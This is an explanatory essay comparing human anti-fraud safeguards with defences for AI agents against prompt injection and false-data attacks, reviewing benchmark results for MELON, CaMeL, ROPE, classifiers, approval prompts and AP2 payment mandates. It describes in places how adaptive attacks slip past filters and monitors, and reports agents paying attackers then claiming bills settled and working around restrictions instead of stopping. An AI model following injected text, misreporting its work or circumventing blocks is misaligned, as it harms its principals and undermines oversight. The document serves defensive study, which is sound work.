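An AI agent that fails less often per message than an employee might not reduce losses, because it may read thousands of messages in the time the employee reads 50. If the agent obeyed one malicious message in 1,000 and the employee obeyed one in 100, the agent would make more mistakes once it handled more than ten times as many malicious messages.

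### Which human traits agents share

| Human trait | In AI agents | What it means for a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to deadlines | Shared, but the words do the work | Remove the message; a wait alone may change nothing |
| Deferring to experts and relatives | Shared | Confirm who sent the request by another route |
| Staying consistent with an earlier "yes" | Shared, with a large effect in newer models | Let a reviewer see the final request without the conversation |
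| Noticing that something has gone wrong | Weaker in the 2025 tests | Have software compare the result with the order |
| Shame about being fooled | No sign of it | The principal can inspect the full record |
| Loneliness | No sign of it, though claims of closeness still work | Company offers no protection |
| Remembering past scams | Only if the software stores them | Keep the record outside the model |
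| Differing from one another | Copies of a model share their weaknesses | Don't rely on a second copy as a check |

Urgency affects people partly by leaving them less time to think. Telling GPT-4o mini it had 60 seconds raised compliance from 13 to 85 percent without making the model run faster or cutting its answer short, so lost thinking time can't explain the result. The sentence about the deadline may have activated something like the "desperate" pattern that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the effect resembles emotion. This hardly matters for a safeguard, because the text causes the effect either way.

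Commitment works in a similar way. A person who has agreed to a small request may agree to the next one because they want to see themselves as consistent. For a model, an earlier "yes" in its context makes another "yes" more likely. A scammer could use this against an agent by starting with a harmless favour, as scammers do with people. A fresh copy of the model that sees only the final request has no earlier "yes" to influence its answer.

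Shame and loneliness make some human victims hide what is happening from their families. An agent has no such reason for secrecy, and its software can log every message it reads and every command it produces. An attacker can still tell the agent to leave something out of its report, so the principal should check the log rather than the agent's summary.

An agent that keeps no memory between sessions can fall for the same trick repeatedly, but its operator can also remove a scammer's messages by clearing its context. Schneier mentions that the AI expert Simon Willison clears a model's context when it goes wrong instead of trying to correct it through argument. A bank can't do the same for a customer like Heitin, who remembered three months of phone calls.

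Copies of the same model can respond differently to the same message, as they did across the 500 repeated conversations in each of Meincke's tests, but in the same circumstances each copy is equally likely to give in. If 1,000 agents with the same setup received the email that worked half the time, about 500 would obey it. Sharing a model also helps defenders, because a developer who trains a weakness out of the model can correct every copy, whereas a bank has to teach its customers one by one and remind them when they forget.

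Attackers can also open an account with an AI company and privately test messages on the same model their target uses, whereas a scammer who rehearses on one pensioner learns only roughly how the next will react. Software that blocks a sender after ten failed attempts would not count these failures, because the target never receives the test messages.

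## Experiments on safeguards for AI agents that resemble those for people

Attackers who can rehearse on the model their target uses can also rehearse against the target's safeguards. Many researchers test safeguards on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated banking, travel booking, team messaging and office work. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, which researchers plant in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. They measure how many attacks succeed. They also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes when nobody is attacking it, because a safeguard that stops attacks by preventing the agent from doing anything would be useless.

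Most of the safeguards that researchers have tested work much better against orders planted in a message than against false information. Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices receives a message that appears to come from a regular supplier and says the supplier's bank details have changed. The new account belongs to a criminal. The message might order the agent to send the money immediately. Or it might give only the false account number, which the agent then uses while doing exactly what its principal asked.

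### Warnings and training

Developers can warn a model by putting a reminder before each email or file not to obey instructions in it, surrounding outside text with markers, or repeating the principal's request after the outside text. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested markers and repetition on GPT-4o with four kinds of attack. On average, attacks succeeded 16.1 percent of the time with no defence, 13.4 percent with markers and 9.2 percent with a repeated request. The most effective attack succeeded 51.0 percent of the time with no defence, 43.6 percent with markers and 28.9 percent with a repeated request. GPT-4o completed 80.4 percent of ordinary tasks with no defence and slightly more with either method.

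The effect of a warning depends on the model. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), researchers told two models not to obey instructions in the material their tools returned. Attacks then succeeded 7.7 percent of the time against Gemma-4 and 26 percent of the time against gpt-oss, which ignored the warning.

Training a model to resist manipulation resembles teaching people about fraud. Developers show the model many malicious messages and adjust it until it ignores them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2 percent of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way. Some commercial models do even better without any added defence. GPT-5.2 followed 0.2 percent of 935 planted instructions in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), and GPT-5.5 followed none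 of 949 in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026).

All of these figures come from fixed attacks, whose wording stayed the same whatever defence they met.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences. In the original published tests, attacks on most of these defences had almost never succeeded. The researchers repeatedly revised their messages based on the results, using automated search, AI models trained to write attacks, and a competition with more than 500 people. They got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

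Marking outside text and repeating the request had stopped up to 99 percent of fixed attacks, but revised attacks beat both defenses more than 95 percent of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2 to 96 percent. Attacks also beat four filters that scan text for malicious instructions, three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent of the time.

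A good score on fixed attacks shows that a defence stops those particular messages, but it is weak evidence that the defence will stop messages written to get around it. The scripted questions that bank tellers ask have the same weakness once scammers know them. When comparing defences, it makes sense to give most weight to tests in which the attacker could revise the message.

The 90 percent figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and their automated search used the filters' confidence scores, which a criminal usually couldn't see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with fewer resources, an AI model that revised each attack over six rounds using only each version's success rate. The revisions raised attack success against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard from 0 to 28 percent. Against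 Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, only 0.3 percent of fixed attacks and 1.8 percent of rewritten ones succeeded.

One of their cases closely resembles the invoice fraud. A user asked the GPT-4o-mini agent to pay a bill stored in a file. In the fixed attack, the file contained a message, written as if from the user, with instructions to transfer money to the attacker's account. PIGuard deleted nearly all of it, and the agent paid nothing. In the rewritten attack, the file looked like an ordinary bill for a small fee, with a notice that the payment account had changed. PIGuard let it through unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

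A reminder not to obey instructions in files would probably do little here, because the agent is obeying its principal, who told it to pay the bill. A warning about this particular fraud, such as one telling the agent never to accept new bank details from a message, might help more. But Ma, Zhu, Nasr and their colleagues tested only general reminders, so their experiments don't show whether a specific warning works better for a model, as it did for people two weeks after a phone call.

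### Asking a second model

A second model can act somewhat like a trusted contact. In one version, it checks incoming text for malicious instructions. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as both the agent and the checker. The average attack success rate fell from 16.1 to 1.3 percent, and the checker raised no false alarms on ordinary tasks. However, it stopped the whole job whenever it found malicious text, even if the agent would have ignored that text. While under attack, the agent completed only 20.8 percent of its tasks, down from 69.1 percent, so an attacker who couldn't steal anything could still stop a company's payments.

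These results also give a rough idea of how often a model and its checker make mistakes together. The most effective attack succeeded 51.0 percent of the time against the agent alone, and the checker missed at least 11.1 percent of the messages. If their mistakes were independent, at least 5.7 percent of attacks would have got past both (0.510 × 0.111), but only 2.5 percent did.

That is surprising, since models often give the same wrong answers in exams. The likely reason is that the two copies of GPT-4o had different jobs. A blunt order is persuasive to an agent but also easy for a checker to spot. An attacker who rewrites the order as an ordinary bill makes it harder to spot, so the joint failure rate against adaptive attacks could be much higher.

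Ma and colleagues tested DRIFT, a defence in which GPT-4o plans the agent's steps and then judges whether each action fits the plan. Rewritten attacks succeeded 6.4 percent of the time when the agent was GPT-4o-mini, from the same company as the judge, and 9.0 percent when it was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, the rates were 52.4 and 34.7 percent. The judge therefore did no worse with an agent from its own company, but this is weak evidence because the two agents differ in many other ways. A proper test would keep the agent and the attacks the same and change only the judge.

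The other version of a second-model check is closer to what a trusted contact does. It compares the agent's next action with the principal's request. Choi and colleagues tested such a checker, called AlignmentCheck, against false data instead of planted orders. They planted text that the agent mistook for genuine records, such as text that made an email seem to come from someone else. GPT-5.2, which almost never obeyed planted orders, acted on the false data 49.1 percent of the time without the checker and 45.4 percent with it.

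AlignmentCheck approved 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the false data as the problem in only one of those 14. A person given the wrong explanation may well approve the action.

The checker reads the same context as the agent, including the attacker's message. In the invoice example, it would see a request to pay an invoice and an agent about to pay one, and would find nothing wrong. This is like calling a customer's daughter and reading her the scammer's story. To detect the fraud, the checker would also need the supplier's earlier account number, from a record that the message couldn't alter.

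Researchers have also tried to detect manipulation inside the agent, much as a bank teller watches a customer for signs of nervousness. *The Agent Knew* describes a gate that reads a model's internal activity and can block an action before the agent takes it. With gpt-oss, the gate reduced the attack success rate from 28.5 to 17.5 percent overall, and from 64 to 35 percent in the banking tasks, without making the agent noticeably less useful. It could therefore pick up signs of manipulation that don't appear in the agent's words. But it still let through more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded without it, and the tests used AgentDojo's standard attacks.

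### A fresh look without the principal's request

A pause alone leaves an agent's context unchanged, and none of these teams tested one. The nearest experiment to a cooling-off period is MELON, in which Zhu and colleagues run the task again with part of the context missing. They remove the principal's request and keep the suspect text. The method works as follows:

1. The agent works normally and proposes its next action, which the software holds.
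2. A second copy of the model receives everything that the agent has read so far, but with a neutral request, such as to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it.
3. The software compares the two copies' actions. If the second copy proposes nearly the same action without knowing what the principal wanted, the outside text is probably causing it, and the software stops the agent.

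The second copy often reaches the attacker's task sooner, because it has no real work to do first. The software therefore keeps a list of everything this copy has proposed and compares the agent's actions with the whole list.

With GPT-4o, MELON reduced average attack success from 16.1 to 0.24 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 80.4 to 68.0 percent. When the researchers also repeated the principal's request after the outside text, attack success was 0.32 percent and the agent completed 76.3 percent of ordinary tasks. The method roughly doubles the number of calls to the model.

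MELON wrongly stopped nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from elsewhere, such as to do everything on an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real risks rather than false alarms. Their argument is reasonable, since anyone who could edit the list could control the agent, but the user still wanted the work done.

The protection largely disappeared when attackers adapted. Nasr and colleagues got past MELON on Llama-3.3-70B 76 percent of the time without using any knowledge of how the defense works, and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of it. Their messages made the model act when the real request was present but not during the second run.

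If the supplier's message orders the agent to transfer money, both copies will probably propose the transfer, and MELON will stop it. If the message only gives a new account number, the second copy may just summarise it, in which case the two actions don't match and the agent pays the criminal. MELON could also block payment of a genuine invoice if the second copy treats "please pay this account" as an instruction.

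A closer equivalent of cooling off would remove the attacker's words and keep the request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar for a chatbot that sells cars. A customer asks for a quote and tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the question into a database search, then deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. The paper proposes this design but does not measure how well it works.

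For invoices, a fresh copy of the model could receive only the amount, the supplier's name, and the old and new account numbers, without the explanation meant to make the account change seem normal. Zhu and colleagues did not test this version.

### Fixing the steps in advance

Precommitment gives the strongest results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. OpenAI uses a related idea when it looks for places where an attacker can both influence an agent and reach a dangerous capability, such as sending data to an outsider.

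The strictest of the six designs in *Design Patterns* resembles a teller script. The model can only choose actions from a fixed list, and it never sees their results. An invoice agent of this kind might only be able to pay a supplier at the account already on file or pass the invoice to a member of staff. It could not use the criminal's account number. When a supplier really changes banks, someone would have to update the file separately, ideally after calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

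CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows the agent more freedom. It divides the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software:

1. A planning model reads only the principal's request and writes a short program that sets out every step. For an invoice, the program might open the file, find the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted file and extracts the details that the program needs. The planning model never sees them.
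3. The software runs the program. It labels each detail with where it came from and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, who may read it.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against rules that the developer has set. One rule might forbid payments to an account number that came from an email.

The plan acts as a precommitment because the planning model writes it before any manipulation can begin. A malicious invoice cannot add a step, such as emailing the customer list to a stranger. *CaMeLoT*, one of several successors, adds formal checks on the plan before it runs.

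According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Later tests confirm that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks, but not that the agent still completes about as many tasks. The table shows Ma and colleagues' results for several defences on GPT-4o-mini, including their own, ROPE, which blocks an action if a sensitive detail in it came from an untrusted source.

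| Defence | Human counterpart | Fixed attacks that succeed | Rewritten attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder before outside text | Warning | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Markers around outside text | Warning | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard | Filter for scam messages | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DRIFT | Fixed plan and second opinion | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
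| ROPE | Limit on where payment details come from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Precommitment and script | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Rewriting the malicious messages made little difference to CaMeL and ROPE because neither defence works by recognising them. Rewording an email doesn't change the fact that it came from outside. Nasr and colleagues tested no defence of this kind, so their 90 percent figures don't apply to it. However, Ma and colleagues' attacker used fewer resources, and a more determined one might find gaps in the rules.

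CaMeL greatly reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed on every model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share fell from 70.2 to 40.4 percent. Rewritten attacks had succeeded against that model only 1.8 percent of the time without CaMeL, so there were very few successful attacks in the test for it to prevent.

One reason for this drawback is that the planning model has to write a program to handle information it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it needs an exact description of what each tool will return, which most agents don't need. Differences in how researchers set this up may explain some of the gap between the original and later results. Other tasks are inherently hard to plan in advance, such as working through a to-do list that the planner isn't allowed to read.

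### False account numbers in a sound plan

A fixed plan prevents the attacker from adding a step, but the criminal in the invoice example doesn't need to add one because the plan already includes a payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of an assistant that emails today's calendar to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the contents of the email, though not its recipient. In the invoice example, the attacker may be able to change the account number.

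Choi and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their false-data attacks on GPT-5.2 are the closest of these experiments to changed bank details.

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter for malicious instructions | 50.0% |
| Second model that compares the action with the request | 45.4% |
| Plan fixed in advance (IsolateGPT) | 40.7% |
| Random codes attached to genuine records | 28.7% |
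| CaMeL without rules about data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with its normal rules | 23.1% |
| Progent, which limits what each action may do | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict rules | 0.0% |

The filter caught none of the 108 attacks because they contained no instructions for it to find. Fixing the plan in advance helped only slightly. Even CaMeL let about a quarter of the attacks through when it only separated planning from reading, because the attacker could still fool the model that extracted the details.

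CaMeL's normal rules should have done better, but Choi and colleagues traced the failures to a programming error that removed the "untrusted" label from details when the second model extracted them. A company that had installed the software would still have been exposed, even though the design wasn't at fault. The strict version also tracks indirect influence, such as when untrusted text determines which part of the program runs. It stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86.5 to 36.5 percent.

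The random codes are a more advanced form of marking. The software adds an unpredictable code to the labels on genuine records, so a forged record lacks it. The codes nearly halved attack success, and the agent still completed 83.3 percent of ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list, such as an extra transaction in an account history that the agent was adding up. The codes also don't protect against a genuine email from a criminal that contains a false account number, because the record is real and only the claim is false.

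A narrow rule might protect invoice payments while interfering less with ordinary tasks than strict tracking of everything. The agent could read the amount and due date from the invoice but take the account number only from the company's own list of suppliers. ROPE works on roughly this principle, and no attack succeeded against it in the banking tasks with GPT-4o-mini. The agent completed 50 percent of the 16 ordinary banking tasks with ROPE and 56 percent without it, a difference of one task.

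### Teams of agents and agents that use a screen

Companies often split work among several agents, and this can undo CaMeL's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL. The first agent received a request to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. It got the data from the second agent and passed a summary to the third, which sent messages. The summary carried a malicious instruction from the database. The third agent treated everything it received from the first as a request from its own user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

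An invoice could take the same route if one agent reads the post and another makes payments, much as a secretary might read a letter aloud to a colleague who thinks the words are the manager's. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for sealed data that the receiving agent's planner can't read.

They tested it on five models with a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own, and never with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time against GPT-4.1, while none succeeded against GPT-5.5, so the test couldn't show any benefit for GPT-5.5. The researchers turned off the rules about data, so the zero rate for multi-CaMeL doesn't cover false account numbers.

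On a separate set of industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Better models seem to be better at planning without seeing the data, so the loss from precommitment may shrink as models improve.

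Agents that work through a screen are harder to protect this way, because the planner can't know what will appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in AgentDojo. At best, the agents reached 57 percent of the performance of leading models without this protection.

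Attackers could still influence which branch of the plan the agent follows. For example, if the plan includes closing cookie notices, a fake one could get the agent to click through to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues propose having an independent model check whether the first has read the screen correctly. But they also designed altered images that make the first model's wrong answer look right to the second, so this check has the same weakness as a contact who hears only the scammer's version of events.

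### How much the principal leaves open

Ma and colleagues found that attacks worked more often when the user left more for the agent to decide. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. In the most precise group, the user specified the action and every detail. In the middle group, the user named the action but left a detail for the agent to find, as in "pay the bill in this file". In the vaguest group, the user told the agent to follow the instructions in an outside document.

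With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3 percent of the time in the most precise group, 63.9 percent in the middle group and 87.5 percent in the vaguest. With PIGuard and rewritten attacks, the rates were 17.3, 31.1 and 54.2 percent. The figures for the vaguest group are less certain because it had only 24 attack cases. A company can move its invoices from the middle group to the most precise one by giving the agent the supplier's account number instead of letting it read the number from the bill.

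Strict defences also reduce task completion most when tasks are vague. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 percent of tasks without a defence, 18.3 percent with DRIFT and 6.7 percent with Progent. With ROPE, it completed 43.3 percent, and rewritten attacks succeeded only 2.9 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on this benchmark because it would have needed too many custom rules. In the study that introduced AgentDyn, agents using CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

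An agent can also deal with a vague request by asking the principal what they meant. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a different defence that turns outside text into an image before the model reads it, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, with its default instructions, often put off a financial action when details were missing, and no attack on it succeeded. The experiments used instructions telling the model that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. A company that gave its invoice agent the same instruction to save time might prevent it from asking the question that would have exposed the false account number.

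## Evidence from AI agents in use: approvals, spending limits and incidents

When an agent stops to ask about an odd account number, the question protects the user only if the user reads it. Companies that sell AI agents already rely on such questions, and Anthropic has measured how carefully people answer them. Payment companies rely more on limits that the user signs in advance. There is much less evidence on how often either safeguard fails when real money is at stake.

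### Asking before data leave the conversation

The confirmation step in ChatGPT is called Safe Url. An agent can leak information by opening a link, because a web address can carry data. If an attacker persuades the agent to open a page on the attacker's site with an employee's name added to the address, the attacker receives the name. Safe Url is meant to detect when something the assistant learned in the conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks them to confirm, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. OpenAI uses the same mechanism in its browser, Atlas, and in its research tool.

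Safe Url doesn't have to recognise a malicious message, and it shows the user the data to be sent instead of the agent's explanation for sending them. OpenAI describes these cases as rare, which should help users take each one seriously. But OpenAI gives no figures on how many leaks the check has stopped, or how often users have approved a transfer they should have refused.

The user may also believe the attacker's message. With the office email that worked half the time, Safe Url might show that the agent was about to send an employee's name and address to an unfamiliar site. A user who knew the company had no such "compliance validation system" would refuse, but this user had asked the agent to research a new employee process and might assume the transfer was part of it. If they opened the email to check, they would read the same false explanation that had misled the agent.

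Blocking the transfer avoids this problem, but telling the agent to try another way risks encouraging it to get around the block. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, much as scammers moved Barry Heitin's savings to a second firm when his bank refused to release them.

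### How carefully people read permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were approving 93 percent of requests at the time, which the security newsletter Resilient Cyber took as a sign that human review was not working as designed. By August 2026 they were approving 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

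If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice the harmful requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

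Only 13.6 percent of testers refused the command they were given. When Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action in place of the user, it blocked 89 percent of them. The published totals show how often the testers and auto mode made the same mistake.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
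| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the software or a tester could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent. That is less than one percentage point more than the software stopped alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the software missed. They refused only six, possibly because the commands it missed tended to look harmless to people.

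Testers also became less careful as they worked, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Part of this drop might come from testers who clicked quickly and so reached their fiftieth request sooner.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the study to justify changing it. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. But people are usually more attentive when they know someone is evaluating them. Even if real users were three times as attentive, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

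### What changes with experience

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. In a February 2026 Anthropic study that jc-aiwiki summarises, new Claude Code users let the agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among people with about ten sessions.

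Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that these interruptions tend to come when something seems unusual. Experienced users may therefore be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. That could be a better use of their attention, but it protects money poorly because a payment may go through before anyone interrupts. People who approve each step also have less need to interrupt, so experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean they are more alert.

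Many users have turned off requests to approve an agent's actions. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of active command-line users had a rule approving certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users who aren't asked can't protect the agent, however good their judgement is, just as a trusted contact can't protect a bank customer after telling the bank to stop calling.

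Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for a whole job, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. People also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't mean they spot danger more often. But a plan is easier to understand than a single command, and it comes up less often. A company's payment software could apply the same idea by approving routine invoices automatically and requiring a person's approval only when the account number has changed.

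That question would need to include the old and new account numbers and the fact that the new one came from an email. Without these details, a person could easily approve a request like "Pay £4,200 to your usual supplier?" Ordinary software should take the details from the company's records, because an agent that believes the email may describe the change as routine.

### Replacing the user with an automated check

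Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise plans. A classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions, looks for ones that are destructive, hard to undo or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user about each action. The count of blocked actions serves as a record of failed attempts, which an agent without a memory would otherwise lack.

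The classifier is not allowed to approve some actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside site. For these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt to publish it and asked the user what to do.

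Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the severity ratings came from another AI model.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, including financial fraud, and tried each one ten times. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there was little room for it to improve the result. The attackers had developed their messages against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not revise them to get past auto mode.

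Attackers who look for gaps in the classifier do better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier at first missed 12 percent of them. After Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting, it missed 7 percent, including attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The information helped the classifier as knowing a customer's usual payments would help a bank teller. But the classifier, like AlignmentCheck, compares actions with what the user wanted, so it could still approve a false invoice.

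### Limits the user signs in advance

An agent can ask the user for approval once before it starts, instead of asking so often that the user may not read the fiftieth request. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a common set of rules for purchases by AI agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login, is now developing it further.

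In AP2, a "mandate" is a digital document that records what the user has authorised. The user signs it with a cryptographic key, so that any later change to the document makes the signature invalid. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how a purchase works when the user will not be there to approve it:

1. The user gives the agent a task. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants and drafts the limits.
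2. A separate screen shows the limits to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The screen then creates the signed mandate.
3. The agent finds a product. The merchant signs the final order, and the agent uses its own key to sign an authorisation for that order.
4. The merchant checks that the order is within the user's limits. The firm that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment in the same way before releasing a payment credential.

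AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires both the screen and the checks to run on ordinary software without a language model. An attacker who has deceived the agent therefore can't use persuasive text to make the merchant's or the wallet's software raise the limit. Card networks can add protection by issuing a token that replaces the card number and works only for that purchase.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the possible limits on payments, and the main documentation adds limits on what the agent may buy. Each set of limits leaves some kinds of fraud possible.

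| Limit | What it controls | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of one payment | A worthless product priced below the maximum |
| Budget and frequency | Total spending and how often the agent may pay | Several small frauds within the total |
| Allowed merchants | Who may receive the money | A dishonest seller on the list |
| Acceptable items | Products and quantities | A fake version of a listed product |
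| Dates and expiry | When the agent may pay | A fraud completed before the deadline |

In one worked example, a user authorises an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition sneakers from a single shop for up to $200 within an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199. If the shop were fraudulent, the user would lose at most $200. Repeated payments also need a limit on the total. An agent allowed to spend $100.50 every month for a year could spend $1,206, but with a budget of $1,000 the software would reject the tenth payment of that size.

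These limits help only if someone sets them. AP2 has no standard cap on spending. It recommends, but does not require, that an authorisation expire as soon as the agent could reasonably have finished the task. Moore's plan for bank customers, by contrast, has a default threshold and a delay before any change takes effect.

The agent also drafts the limits, so if it has already read a fraudulent shop's website, it might put that shop on the list of allowed merchants. The user could spot this before signing, but only by reading the request more carefully than most of Anthropic's testers read theirs. A payment system could avoid this by fixing the limits before the agent reads any outside text, as CaMeL does, or by using settings the user chose weeks earlier.

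For an invoice, the company would also have to tie the allowed payee to a verified bank account. AP2 identifies a merchant by an ID number, a name and sometimes a website. A criminal who used the real supplier's name with a different account would fail the check only if the ID were linked to the supplier's genuine account.

### Challenges instead of holds

AP2 has no equivalent of a bank's hold. If an order meets the limits, the agent can buy immediately, even if the purchase is unusual for that user. A user can set an earliest payment date, which works as a cooling-off period, but nobody has to examine the order during that period.

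AP2 does let the bank, the merchant or the wallet issue a "challenge", which requires the user to return and confirm the purchase, for instance in a banking app. An early version of the protocol gives the example of someone who tells an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $1,000. The merchant has three kinds of seat that fit the request, so it asks the user to choose.

The merchant in that example can also decide to sell the cheapest seats without asking the user. AP2 leaves merchants to weigh the risk of an unhappy customer against that of losing the sale, and a fraudulent merchant has no reason to ask. A challenge from the bank is more useful, because the bank gains nothing from the sale and can compare the payment with the customer's past ones. The protocol leaves fraud detection to these firms' existing systems, so a bank could still hold an agent's payment under its own rules.

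The British rollout is recent. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that Visa launched its Agentic Ready programme in March 2026, with Britain included in the first phase. AP2's documents describe a design for agent payments, so they cannot show how much fraud the limits prevent in practice.

### Who bears the loss when an agent is deceived

The early version of AP2 contains a table of disputes and the evidence that might settle them. The disputes include an agent buying the wrong item, a merchant never delivering and a thief taking over the user's account. The table has no entry for an agent deceived by a seller or an email. It is only guidance, because each payment network writes its own liability rules.

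A signed mandate could count against the user in such a dispute. If the agent stayed within its limits, the record shows that the user authorised this kind of purchase, but not that the seller lied to the agent.

British law has no settled answer either. Payment firms generally bear the loss from unauthorised payments, but the law firm Pinsent Masons considers it unclear whether the consumer, the AI developer, the payment firm or the merchant would pay when an agent goes wrong. In law, a principal is typically responsible for what an agent does within its remit, so somebody would first have to establish whether the agent had exceeded its authority. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised the same problem in a speech that Pinsent Masons reports.

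This could make liability depend on how the attacker deceived the agent. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order. If a criminal sends a matching invoice with a false account number and the agent pays it, the agent has done what its principal asked, so the principal might bear the loss. If the attacker instead used hidden text to make the agent send money to a stranger, the principal could argue that the payment was unauthorised and that the payment firm should refund it.

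If British courts followed this reasoning, principals would have a weaker claim to a refund for payments caused by false account numbers than for those caused by hidden instructions, even though false account numbers are harder to stop.

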